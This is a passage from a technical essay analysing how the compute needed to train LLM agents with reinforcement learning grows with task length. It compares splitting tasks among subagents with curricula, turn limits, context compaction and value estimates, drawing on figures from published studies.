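If the orchestrator takes one step to start 100 subagents, and each works for 15 steps, the stage counts as 16 critical steps although the system has taken 1,501. With ten subagents it would also count as 16. The limit therefore favors finishing sooner but doesn't restrict the extra parallel work. *Kimi K2.5* reports that delay was up to 4.5 times shorter than with a single agent, but the total work could still be higher. For example, ten equally fast subagents that stayed busy throughout and finished 4.5 times sooner would have done about 2.2 times as much work as the single agent.

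These results don't show how the cost of training an orchestrator grows with task length, and there is little other evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no public industrial system other than Kimi K2.5 that explicitly discloses this kind of training, and says the details released for Kimi K2.5 aren't enough to reproduce its training.

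The earlier rough estimate put the exponent at 2 because, as the task grows, a single orchestrator makes more decisions and each of its rollouts gets longer. Adding a middle layer of coordinators changes that estimate. For 100 million tokens of work, a single orchestrator makes 1,000 assignments. If the number of rollouts needed is proportional to the number of assignments, the training compute is proportional to 1,000 × 100 million, or 100 billion. With ten middle coordinators, the top orchestrator makes ten assignments, which gives 10 × 100 million, or one billion. A middle coordinator makes 100 assignments on a task of ten million tokens, which gives 100 × 10 million, also one billion. The total is two billion, fifty times less than with a single orchestrator.

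Under this heuristic, the top orchestrator needs a fixed number of rollouts if every coordinator makes a fixed number of assignments and developers add layers as tasks grow. The cost of training it grows in proportion to task length, and each lower level costs less to train because its rollouts are shorter. The exponent on task length falls from 2 to 1. This assumes that coordinators on the same level can share what they learn, and that developers can check the result of each ten-million-token stretch separately. If nobody checks those stretches at deployment, the middle coordinators have to become more reliable as the task grows, so they again need more rollouts.

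## How much whole-task training is still needed once the parts are trained?

Even after every subagent and coordinator has learned its own job, the developer may still have to train on complete attempts, because some mistakes appear only when the whole task runs. Complete attempts are the longest and most expensive rollouts, so the more of them the developer still has to run, the less splitting can save.

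### A ceiling on the saving

Suppose whole-task training would take $N$ rollouts at a cost of $c$ each. After training on the parts, the developer still needs a fraction $f$ of those rollouts. If training and coordinating the parts costs $P$, then

$$\text{saving} = \frac{Nc}{fNc+P} \le \frac{1}{f}$$

If training the parts first reduces the number of whole-task rollouts needed from 10,000 to 500, $f$ is 5% and the total cost of training falls by at most a factor of 20. It would fall that far only if training the parts cost nothing. If training them costs as much as another 500 whole-task rollouts, the total falls by a factor of 10.

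The bound assumes that each remaining rollout uses as much compute as before. Fresh contexts can reduce that compute, but a developer can reset contexts without training on subtasks. A rollout that covers half of the task counts as half a rollout, so $f$ is really a share of compute.

The exponent depends on how $f$ changes with length. The table below assumes, as in the earlier rough argument, that the number of rollouts and the cost of each both grow in proportion to length. Costs are in units of one rollout at length 1 and exclude the cost of training the parts.

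| Task length | Whole-task training only | 5% of the rollouts remain | 500 rollouts remain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 50,000 |

If training still needs 5% of the whole-task rollouts at every length, their cost still grows with the square of length, and the saving is at most a factor of 20. If 500 rollouts are enough at every length, their cost grows only in proportion to length, and the saving at length 100 could reach a factor of 2,000. In an intermediate case, for example, the number of rollouts needed grows with the square root of length, and their cost grows as length to the power 1.5.

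Whether a constant number of rollouts is enough depends on how much the hand-offs have in common. In a task with ten hand-offs, 500 rollouts contain 5,000 of them, and in a task with 100 they contain 50,000. If most hand-offs go wrong in similar ways, longer tasks give more practice per rollout, and 500 may be enough. If each hand-off goes wrong in its own way, the model gets 500 tries at each one in both tasks. But the failure rate at each hand-off must again be ten times lower in the longer task, so the model needs about ten times as many rollouts. In that case $f$ doesn't fall, and splitting reduces the amount of training by only a constant factor.

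Even a developer who needed no whole-task training would still have to pay for whole-task tests, whose cost grows at least in proportion to task length. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 complete runs, however long the task is.

### What each failure costs to repair

Suppose an online shop sells only in euros, and an agent has to add support for dollars. An orchestrator splits the work into ten subtasks of 100,000 tokens each, so a complete attempt takes a million tokens. The second subtask adds a currency to every price in the database, the fifth updates the checkout, the seventh handles refunds, and the ninth produces the monthly sales report.

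During training, the checkout subagent always started from a clean copy of the shop that the developer had prepared. When the whole task is run, the database subagent leaves the old price column next to the new one. Its tests pass, but the checkout subagent has never seen two price columns and uses the wrong one. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) describes the same problem in robots that assemble furniture, where one subtask can end in a position from which the policy for the next subtask can't start.

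To fix this, the developer can train the checkout subagent on the states that earlier subagents actually leave behind. Running the first four subtasks takes 400,000 tokens, but eight attempts at the checkout can all start from the same saved copy. The first four subtasks and the eight checkout attempts together take 1.2 million tokens, compared with 8 million for eight complete attempts. A single complete attempt can also supply starting states for all ten subtasks. With eight attempts at each subtask, the complete attempt would account for a ninth of the tokens. The saved states go out of date as training changes the earlier subagents, so the developer has to keep producing new ones.

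Training a subagent to pass on the information that later subtasks need can take longer rollouts. Suppose the database subagent notices that old orders have no currency recorded but leaves this out of its summary, so the refund subagent assumes they were in dollars. Fixing that single run means redoing the refund subtask with the missing fact, which takes about 100,000 tokens. Training the database subagent to write a better summary takes more, because nobody can tell that the fact mattered until the refund tests run. If everything between the two subtasks also has to run, each practice rollout covers six subtasks and takes 600,000 tokens. These rollouts will get longer as tasks do if longer tasks put more subtasks between finding a fact and using it.

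Two correct subtasks can also conflict. For example, the checkout converts each item to euros and rounds it to the nearest cent, while the sales report converts and rounds only the monthly total. Both pass their own tests, but the totals don't match. Someone has to choose one rule, change one of the subtasks and test both again. In training, a rollout can start from a saved state and cover just these two subtasks. It then takes 200,000 tokens, and the developer has to write a joint check. The orchestrator could instead put the rounding rule in both briefs. But if it has to learn to do this from the result of the whole task, each training example requires a complete attempt.

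The repairs that take less compute all require knowing which subtasks caused the failure. If the developer knows only that the finished shop charges the wrong amount, they have to run complete attempts until they find the cause or until training over many attempts corrects the failure without identifying it.

Liu's lecture notes in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* recommend training the two levels of a hierarchy separately and then adapting at least one to the other, because small mismatches can build up over a long task if both stay frozen. Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K2.5, adapting only the orchestrator.

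### Skills learned separately

Several experiments have tested whether a model can combine skills it learned one at a time. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models pairs of maths skills separately, often to above 69% accuracy on each. In almost all cases, the models still failed on problems that needed both skills.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using exercises on data structures, the formats in which programs store information. Each separate exercise consists of one operation, such as inserting a number into a list. In a combined exercise, the model must carry out a series of operations and is rewarded only if the final state is correct. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on each kind of exercise, with problems of size 5 to 10,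 and tested both copies on sizes up to 30.

Training on separate operations improved those operations but helped only slightly with a chain of insertions, and little or not at all with a chain that mixed insertions and deletions. On a task that required merging the results of different branches, every model was nearly perfect at the separate steps, but the model trained on those steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as problems grew. Training on combined exercises improved the combined tasks and mostly preserved or improved the separate skills. A small test with real tool calls showed the same pattern.

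He and colleagues explain this with a bound on the chance of failing a combined task with $T$ steps:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on separate exercises, and $C_T$ measures how well those exercises cover the situations in the combined task. With ideal coverage, $C_T$ is $T$, so for a 1% error rate over 30 steps, the bound allows a failure rate of up to 30%. If one of those situations is ten times rarer in the exercises than under ideal coverage, $C_T$ rises to at least 300, and the bound guarantees nothing. In the shop, two price columns would be such a situation. When branches merge, the combined task can also include choices that no separate exercise contains, so even perfect scores on the parts don't guarantee success on the whole.

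The two copies trained for the same number of steps but probably not with the same compute, since a series of operations usually takes more tokens than one. The model also had to carry out the whole series in a single answer. If an ordinary program had called the model once per operation and passed on the updated data structure, each call would have looked much like a separate exercise. So the results are strongest as evidence against training on parts and then deploying one undivided agent, and weaker as evidence about an agent that also works in parts at deployment.

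Practice at combining skills doesn't need to be as long as the whole task, though. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen worked examples with two parts improved through reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Models that knew the individual skills but had seen no combined examples didn't improve. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of maths problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40.3% when trained on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

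Training on short combinations of skills can work better than training on long ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed one way of routing intermediate results from the training data, then put it back in chains of different lengths. Shorter chains restored performance on unseen problems better than longer ones. The order of training also matters. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that models handled longer chains better if they learned the individual skills before reinforcement learning on combinations.

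If practice with two or three adjacent subtasks were enough at every task length, each correction rollout would have a fixed cost and $f$ would fall as tasks got longer. In the shop example, such practice could fix the checkout's starting state, but probably not a summary that leaves out a fact needed five subtasks later. The tests of short combinations also stop at about five parts, so we can't assume that practice on pairs would prepare a model for a task with a hundred parts.

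### Training at the target length

In the workflow experiment described earlier, a small model trained on four-action workflows mostly failed on longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* also trained the model at the longer lengths. The model then completed all 20 test workflows with eight actions and 17 of 20 with sixteen.

This correction took few complete workflows. Every training set contained 800 actions, either as 200 workflows of four actions or as 50 of sixteen. The model therefore needed no more example actions to learn the longer task, although longer workflows have longer prompts. But the training was supervised, so it supplied the right action at every step. In reinforcement learning, the model would have to find those actions itself, and training would also require compute for all its failed attempts.

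Changing the prompt worked about as well as training at the target length. The full prompt shows every table the workflow has produced so far. When the prompt showed the contents of only the tables needed for the next action, the model trained on four actions completed all 20 eight-action workflows and 18 of 20 sixteen-action ones without further training. At least in this small system, limiting the prompt this way can apparently replace most of the training on long workflows.

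However, the evaluation program chose those tables using the correct next action, which an orchestrator wouldn't know. With a simpler rule that showed the two most recent tables, none of 20 sixteen-action workflows were completed in one test and four of 20 were completed in another. An orchestrator might need its own whole-task training to learn what to include.

Models that learn from short briefs can also come to depend on them. Three versions trained on sixteen-action workflows with only the selected tables visible each completed all 50 test workflows in that format, but none when every table was visible. A developer who changes the hand-off format may therefore have to retrain the subagents.

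Adding longer tasks to the training data didn't always help. In a simulated science laboratory, a 27-billion-parameter model trained on short and long tasks chose the expected action 82% of the time, compared with 70% after training on short tasks only. Yet it completed 27 of 90 attempts, while the model trained only on short tasks completed 46. Accuracy on individual steps is therefore a poor guide to whether whole-task training has worked. The training sets differed in more than length, so this result doesn't show that long tasks do harm.

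### What remains in real agent training

No published study appears to measure $f$ at several task lengths, or to train the same agent with and without a final whole-task stage while counting all the compute. A few projects give partial answers at a single length.

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on parts of software repair, such as finding the right file, editing the code and writing a test. The model then learned to work as an agent by imitating complete attempts recorded from another model. With 100 of these attempts, it matched the best score that the same model reached with all 5,016 but without the training on parts. The 100 attempts contain about 8 million tokens, compared with about 400 million for the full set, so $f$ is about 2% and the bound allows a saving of up to 48 times.

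But preparing the model took about 150 billion tokens, over 370 times as many as the original model needed for its whole adaptation. If the only aim had been to match that score, splitting would have used far more tokens than it saved. The preparation also led to a higher final score (48.6% on SWE-bench Verified) and gave the model skills it could use on other coding tasks. It covered more than the parts, too. More than half of the tokens came from repeated synthetic data that included reasoning and agent-style interaction, so the model may have learned some things about complete tasks.

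*PivotRL* (2026), from Nvidia and UC Berkeley, comes closer to removing whole-task rollouts. It starts from recordings of expert attempts and picks a point partway through one. The model generates only the next turn, and a verifier checks whether that action is an acceptable equivalent of the expert's. At 71% of randomly chosen points, the model's actions either all passed or all failed, which teaches it nothing, so the method trains only on difficult points with mixed results.

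In *PivotRL*, the model reached about the same accuracy on SWE-bench as with end-to-end reinforcement learning, using about four times fewer turns and 5.5 times less time, and it never had to finish a repair during training. But the method relied on complete expert attempts, which also took resources to produce, and *PivotRL* tested only one range of task lengths. Each training turn also includes all the preceding history, so the compute per turn still grows with task length. And because the reward doesn't depend on the finished patch, it can't reveal a conflict that the expert's attempt didn't run into.

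A model trained to imitate the same expert attempts scored 37.4% on SWE-bench, compared with 32.7% for one trained with PivotRL. The likely reason to prefer PivotRL anyway is that imitation damaged other abilities. Across four kinds of agent training, imitation lowered scores on eight unrelated benchmarks by an average of 9.8 points, while PivotRL left them almost unchanged. For its production model Nemotron-3-Super, Nvidia used PivotRL alongside imitation and end-to-end reinforcement learning, so it still trained on whole tasks.

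The longest tasks are in *KLong*, where Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce research papers. A complete attempt can take more than 12 hours, which they considered too long for end-to-end reinforcement learning. They recorded thousands of attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and cut them into overlapping pieces that fit in the model's context. Every piece began with the task and the material from reading the paper. They trained the model to imitate these pieces, then used reinforcement learning with time limits that increased from two hours to four and then six.

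| Training stage | Score on PaperBench | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| General supervised training | 38.6 | |
| Imitation of split attempts | 55.9 | +17.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 | +1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 | +1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 | +3.9 |

Imitating the pieces provided 72% of the total gain and increased the average attempt from 115 turns to 733. So a model can learn to keep working for hours without seeing a full attempt in one context. The largest gain from reinforcement learning came at the longest time limit, which suggests that the model still learned something from longer rollouts that it hadn't learned from the pieces. But the model had also trained longer by then, and no comparison run used the same compute on two-hour rollouts.

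None of the reinforcement learning covered a complete 12-hour attempt. If each stage had used the same number of rollouts, the time limits would have cut total rollout time to a third of that for 12-hour attempts. Training on unfinished work was possible because a judge model scored it against a detailed list of requirements. With a single pass-or-fail test at the end, nearly all the two-hour attempts would have received no reward. The scores don't show how much compute each stage used, and the total must also include Claude's complete attempts.

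### Do developers train on the whole task at all?

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, 2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that developers were mostly training on the parts. He thought models were being trained with reinforcement learning to do the individual tasks within a long attempt more reliably, "rather than being trained on the end result of the trajectory itself". He said the long-range behaviour then came from prompting and letting the model run for longer. If he was right, useful agents already existed with $f$ close to zero.

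Lambert's main evidence is OpenAI's short description of how it trained Deep Research, a product that generates millions of tokens per query. OpenAI said it used real-world tasks that required a browser and Python, and the same training methods as for its first reasoning model. Lambert inferred that this training strengthened shorter skills, and thought the same was probably true of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. But the description could fit training on complete research questions equally well, so it's weak evidence about $f$.

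Lambert also considered whether training on sparse final rewards could work for much longer tasks, with rollouts of 1 million to 100 million tokens instead of 10,000 to 100,000. In its favour, developers once expected to need rewards for each reasoning step in maths and code, but simpler training on final answers worked better. However, hard problems take many attempts, which become impractical when feedback takes hours or days. He compared the problem to complex robotics, where end-to-end reinforcement learning isn't the leading method, and described himself as slightly pessimistic.

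Later work shows that agents can be trained on the final results of fairly long tasks. Moonshot trained its orchestrator this way, and Sun and colleagues trained their context-folding agent end to end. Neither project shows how well the same agent would have done if trained only on the parts, so Lambert could still be right that most of the ability comes from that training.

### When short training reaches much further

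Training on short tasks sometimes carries over to much longer ones, which is the best argument for leaving out long rollouts. Kim and colleagues saw this in their controlled tasks, and Reasoning Cache kept improving at reasoning lengths far beyond those used in its training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) report the widest range in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, with test tasks 2 to 64 times as long as the training tasks.

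Their harness, the Recursive Language Model, keeps a long input outside the model's context, in a programming environment. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends them to subagents and combines the answers. A loop that labels 20 passages and counts the results can also handle 200, so the main model writes nearly the same code for both inputs, and each subagent still gets a short passage. No single call therefore looks unfamiliar, even though the whole task is new.

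Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the short versions of six tasks. For one task, the training inputs were 32,000 to 64,000 tokens long and the test inputs were 2 to 4 million. With the recursive harness, rewards on the long versions closely followed those on the short ones. The same model without a harness often learned the short tasks faster but did much worse on the long ones. For these tasks, the developer needs no long rollouts, so training cost doesn't grow with task length over the tested range.

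A more conventional coding harness also had subagents, but on tasks that code alone couldn't solve, its model still learned habits that worked only for short inputs, such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out long lists by hand. The developer therefore has to check that the strategy learned on short tasks also suits longer ones, because the score on short tasks won't show this.

For more complicated work, the researchers trained individual calls in artificial situations, with fake replies in place of real subagents, so they didn't have to run the whole system during training. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way improved by 26.9% on average across eight difficult benchmarks and used about half as many tokens as it did before this training. Because the comparison was with the model before this training, it doesn't show how much whole-task training would have added.

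In most of these tests, a longer task meant a longer input to search, label or compare, with few decisions that depended on earlier ones. Repricing ten times as many products in a shop would be longer in the same way, but adding ten times as many interdependent features to a program would make later subagents start from code that no short training task had produced.

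## Can training on undivided tasks achieve the same savings?

The model in the recursive harness trained only on short tasks, and a single agent can do that too. The savings from splitting should therefore be measured against the best undivided method. Suppose splitting a task cuts training cost by a factor of 40 compared with running full-length attempts from the start. If a single agent that starts on shorter tasks and resets its context already cuts the cost by a factor of 20, splitting accounts for only the remaining factor of two.

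### Chaining short problems into long ones

*h1* tests a curriculum on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. It chains the problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next. For example, the first problem might ask what a babysitter earned, and the second might use ten times that amount as the price of a wallet. The model sees the whole chain in one prompt, and only the last answer earns a reward. Training starts with single problems and adds one problem to the chain every 200 steps, up to five.

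The table gives the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters. The four trained versions used the same amount of compute.

| Training | One problem | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
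| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum works because each stage makes the next one learnable. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, before the model had trained on any chains of four. If every problem were equally hard, the share of eight-attempt groups with no successes would fall from 57% to 26%, so the model could learn from many more groups.

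But 9.8% is still low, since a model that solves 86% of single problems would solve 47% of five-problem chains if its errors were independent. An ordinary program could give the untrained model one problem at a time and copy each answer into the next prompt. At 82.8% accuracy per problem, this would solve about 39% of the chains if the changed numbers didn't make the problems harder. So on this task, splitting at deployment would probably beat the curriculum without any training. The comparison is biased toward splitting, though, because the prompt already lists the steps.

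### Why a curriculum can replace separate checks

The theorem in *h1* explains how final rewards alone can be enough. Let $q_j$ be the probability that the model gets step $j$ right when all earlier steps are right. The model completes all $h$ steps with probability $s_h = q_1q_2\cdots q_h$. The proof concerns the signal-to-noise ratio of an update, which is the squared size of the update's useful part divided by its variance. When the model makes $N$ attempts and is rewarded only for completing all $h$ steps, this ratio is proportional to $N s_h$.

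Training directly at the full length $H$ therefore needs a batch that grows as $1/s_H$. At 90% success per step, a 100-step task needs about 37,600 attempts, compared with the 194 calculated earlier for a 50-step task. The useful part of the update also shrinks exponentially with $H$, so even a noise-free update would improve the model very little.

A curriculum trains one new step at a time. The developer chooses a success rate $c$ for the finished task and moves on from step $k$ once $q_k$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$, where

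$$(1-\varepsilon)^H = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \approx \frac{-\ln c}{H}$$

If $c$ is 50%, at least half of all attempts get through the earlier steps and reach the new one. As with separate subtasks, rare failures then limit learning. Near the end of a stage, mistakes on the new step occur about once in 72 tries for a 50-step task and once in 144 for a 100-step task. The batch size therefore has to grow linearly with $H$ instead of exponentially.

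*h1* repeats the calculation with a reward after every correct step and gets the same linear growth. The model learns the early steps first because it reaches them most often, which creates a curriculum automatically. In this simplified setting, a curriculum with final rewards does as well as checking each step separately, apart from constant factors.

The theorem gives the batch for one good update, however, and the total cost still favours subtasks in one respect. Suppose each of the $H$ stages needs a fixed number of updates. Every batch contains about $H$ attempts, and an attempt at stage $k$ takes $k$ steps, so the total is proportional to

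$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} H\,k \approx \frac{H^3}{2}$$

If a developer can save a correct state just before step $k$ and check the result just after it, each attempt needs only one step, and the total is proportional to $H^2$. Subtasks lower the exponent by one here compared with a curriculum, because a curriculum has to repeat all the earlier steps to reach the one being trained.

This advantage depends on the theorem's assumption that each step has its own parameters, which training on shorter chains can't improve, in addition to a basic skill that all steps share. If the shared skill were the only thing to learn, a long attempt would practise it $H$ times. By the same kind of calculation, the batch size then wouldn't grow with length, and both the curriculum and the subtasks would need total training proportional to $H$. How much splitting adds to a curriculum therefore depends on whether long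 tasks mostly repeat skills or keep requiring new ones.

The theorem also assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps and that it gets each new step right reasonably often from the start. A curriculum can get stuck at a step that the model rarely gets right at first. It also needs checkable tasks of intermediate lengths, which chained maths problems provide automatically. For an agent that rebuilds programs, the developer could use smaller programs with their own tests, without dividing the large ones.

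Long training tasks are often scarce, so *h1* also tested curricula with more short chains and fewer long ones. A mild shift towards short chains gave about the same accuracy but took more training tokens, so using fewer long tasks required more compute.

### What the fitted exponents measure

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly fitted exponents to the growth in training in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*. Their model reads a list of invented facts and rules about people, then picks which of four statements follows from them. The reward depends only on this final choice. The task's depth is the number of inferences between the given facts and the correct statement. In the main comparison, a rule may require two facts at once.

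The experiment measured how many training steps a 4-billion-parameter model, trained separately for each target depth, needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems. The curriculum started at depth 8 and went four levels deeper whenever training accuracy reached 70%.

| Training problems | Exponent for training steps | Increase for ten times the depth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Curriculum | 1.33 | 21 times |
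| All depths mixed | 1.70 | 50 times |
| Target depth only | 2.36 | 229 times |

Changing the order of training problems can therefore change the exponent, even without subtasks. But these exponents measure growth in training steps, not compute. Each step uses 2,048 attempts, so they mainly describe how many attempts the model needs, and they leave out the longer prompts and answers of deeper problems. For mixed depths, Wang and colleagues report an exponent of 2.26 in FLOPs, compared with 1.67 in steps for the same runs. They give no FLOP exponent for the curriculum. It would be about 1.9 if the difference were the same, but the difference may not be the same because the curriculum also changes how long the answers are at each point in training.

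Depth also differs from token length. When Wang and colleagues fitted training steps to prompt length instead of depth, the exponent for mixed depths rose to 2.09. None of these figures can be used as the exponent in a forecast based on how long tasks take humans.

The kind of reasoning affected the exponent more than the curriculum did. With mixed depths, the exponent was 1.05 for simple if-then rules and 2.60 for rules that also used "and", "not", "or" and "for all". A curriculum reduced the 2.60 only to 2.30. The exponent also depended on the training algorithm. On rules that combine two facts, it was 2.05 with GRPO, an older algorithm, and 1.70 with the default. An exponent measured for one agent may therefore change when its developer changes the tasks or the training method.

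Even training on the target depth alone followed a power law, whereas *h1* predicts exponential growth. The multiple-choice format may explain this, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time at any depth, so successes never become exponentially rare. Guessing works this often in few agent tasks, since random edits almost never make a program pass its tests. Training on mixed lengths also worked here but failed badly in *h1*, so that failure may be partly due to the particular training run.

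With the richest set of rules, models trained on shallow problems did no better than guessing at about three times the training depth. They had no tools and never had to recover from a failed command, and all the facts they needed were in the prompt. Wang and colleagues caution that the power laws may not hold beyond the limited range of depths they fitted. They didn't train an agent that splits the same problems into subtasks, so there is no exponent for splitting to compare with 1.33.

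### Longer attempts for better agents

Real agent tasks can be hard to order by length, so some developers train on the same tasks throughout and raise the number of turns the agent may take before an attempt counts as a failure.

In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) first tested fixed turn limits in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps for things like email and payments. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a limit of 10 turns, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on about 17% of tasks. That rose to about 60% with a limit of 30 turns. Raising the limit further, up to 60 turns, made little difference to the results and mostly made attempts use more compute.

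The method sets the turn limit based on the agent's recent successes. If nine-tenths of them took at most 20 turns, the method adds 10 to get a target of 30, then moves the current limit a tenth of the way towards it. The limit can also go down. Whether it started at 10 or 50 turns, the limit settled in the range where more turns no longer helped.

A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded in 77.9% of attempts, compared with 65.8% under a fixed limit of 50 turns and 67.5% under the better of two schedules that only raise the limit. In the middle of training, it used 25% fewer tokens per step than under the fixed limit. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, the total saving was 28% by the time the success rate reached 50%. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the length of the tasks, so their results don't give an exponent for how cost grows with length. A better limit avoids unnecessary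 turns, but the agent still has to take the turns a long task requires.

They cite a 2023 result by Hilton, Tang and Schulman, in which task length changed the coefficient of a scaling law but not its exponent. That law concerns the best use of a compute budget. Its coefficient could still rise steeply with task length, so the result doesn't mean that long tasks have a favourable exponent in the sense used here.

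*Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the turn limit on a fixed schedule while training a research agent that searches the web and inspects images. The limit was 25 turns for the first five training steps, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. The 512 attempts in each step took an average of 14.8 minutes to run at the 25-turn limit and 25.3 minutes over the remaining steps, excluding the time for updates.

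These times suggest that the schedule saved little compute directly. The 25 steps took about 9.7 hours of rollouts, and would have taken about 10.5 hours if the first five had been as slow as the rest. That is a saving of about 8%, or somewhat more if the weak early agent would have wasted even more time with 75 turns. Average tool calls rose only from 14.3 to 21.7 while the limit tripled, so most attempts ended well before reaching the limit.

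A larger benefit might come from more useful practice. A comparison run allowed 75 turns from the start did no better at first than a run limited to 25, and its results then got worse. But a stronger model apparently guided the 75-turn run throughout, while the main run had such guidance only for its first five steps. Extended guidance also seemed to harm another run, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the turn limit. Tang and colleagues also haven't added up the total compute, which includes a stretch of training they abandoned before restarting from an earlier checkpoint.

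More training on the later parts of tasks isn't always better. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, had an 8-billion-parameter model imitate about 59,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model at tasks on a command line. They cut off the recordings at four different lengths:

| Tokens kept from each recording | Training time | Tasks solved at least once in eight attempts | Successful attempts |
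|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,096 | 10.2 h | 24 | 78 |
| 8,192 | 21.7 h | 25 | 97 |
| 12,288 | 35.4 h | 29 | 111 |
| 16,384 | 50.8 h | 26 | 110 |

Training time grew fivefold when the cutoff was four times longer, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 1.16. Models trained on the shortest recordings tended to stop too early, while those trained on the longest kept working when it no longer helped, which Dang and colleagues call over-persistence. Successful runs averaged 12.7 turns for the models trained on the longest recordings, compared with 10.8 for the models trained on 12,288 tokens.

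Training on shorter sequences first did better. Dang and colleagues trained on the first 8,192 tokens of every recording, then extended only half of the long ones to 16,384, choosing those whose continuations the model already rated most likely. Total training time fell by 23%, and the number of successful attempts rose from 110 to 122. Because this was imitation learning, the model was given a correct answer for every token and ran no attempts of its own during training. The study supports using a curriculum to reduce the time spent on model updates, but it doesn't show how many rollouts a curriculum would save in reinforcement learning.

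### Cheaper long contexts

A curriculum doesn't shorten the last attempts, so a single agent also needs a way to limit the compute spent on their contexts. Compaction does this in the same way as the context resets in Reasoning Cache, as long as the summaries stay short. The agent doesn't need an orchestrator, but compaction by itself gives no extra feedback and doesn't reduce the number of attempts.

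In their conference talk *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Taylor and Taylor (2026) suggest training an agent to write better summaries as it learns the task itself. Their example of a very long task is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which they guess took the equivalent of tens or hundreds of billions of tokens of thought. At 100 billion tokens, an agent with a million-token context would need about 100,000 summaries in a row. Even if each summary had a 99.99% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving them all.

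Taylor and Taylor propose tools that let the agent keep notes in files, search its earlier work and build an archive of results. The agent can then look up facts missing from its latest summary, though this takes some extra turns. Other tools can't remove the delay caused by having one agent do all the writing. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would take about 32 years to write 100 billion tokens, whereas many subagents could work at the same time. This difference may determine whether a very long task is practical to attempt.

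Changing the attention mechanism can save as much compute as a reset. If each token draws on only $k$ earlier tokens instead of all of them, and choosing them costs nothing, the compute for a rollout of $T$ tokens becomes

$$24nd^2T\left(1+\frac{k}{6d}\right)$$

which grows in proportion to $T$. At width 8,192, with $k$ also 8,192, a million tokens take 1.17 of the units used earlier, compared with 11.2 for full attention and 2.0 for contexts of 100,000 tokens.

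Some sparse attention methods can choose from any of the earlier tokens, but they must first score each one. If scoring takes a twentieth of the compute of full attention, it adds about 0.5 units at one million tokens and 51 at ten million, so compute still grows quadratically, though with a smaller constant. These methods must also keep all the earlier keys and values in memory. Linear attention avoids both problems by compressing the past into a store of fixed size, so it can lose details, much as a summary can. None of these designs helps the agent find its first success or work out which action led to it.

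### Credit before the end

Value estimates address the number of attempts instead. Let $V_t$ be the true probability, after $t$ actions, that the attempt will succeed. The natural credit for action $t$ is the change $V_t - V_{t-1}$. This probability starts at the success rate $p$ and ends at 0 or 1, and on average its changes satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[(V_t-V_{t-1})^2\right] = p(1-p) \le \frac14$$

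however many actions the task takes. With exact probabilities, the total noise in the update therefore stays bounded, whereas with a single final reward it grows with $T$. By the earlier rough argument, the number of rollouts needed would then stop growing with length, and the exponent for undivided training would fall from 2 to 1.

In practice, value estimates come from a trained model, which can learn to predict success only from attempts that succeeded. If there are none yet, the model can't help, and the developer still needs a curriculum or separate checks. Its errors may also build up over a long task, as they did in the robot experiments by Park and colleagues. A value model as large as the agent roughly doubles the compute for each update, though this factor doesn't grow with task length.

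Taylor and Taylor point out that value estimates also shorten the wait, since training can use an estimate before the attempt has finished. Without one, the version of the agent that produced a long attempt may be outdated by the time the attempt ends. In their experience, training normally tolerates a lag of up to eight updates, so if a developer updates the agent every hour, any attempt longer than eight hours exceeds the limit. However, training that uses estimates early inherits their errors.

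A stronger model can provide early feedback too. The first steps of Long-MDR's training favoured tokens to which a 27-billion-parameter model assigned a higher probability than the 9-billion-parameter agent did. In a ten-step test, the agent scored higher with this feedback than without it at both checks, although its score fell from the first check to the second. A developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to provide this feedback.

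### Which savings need subtasks

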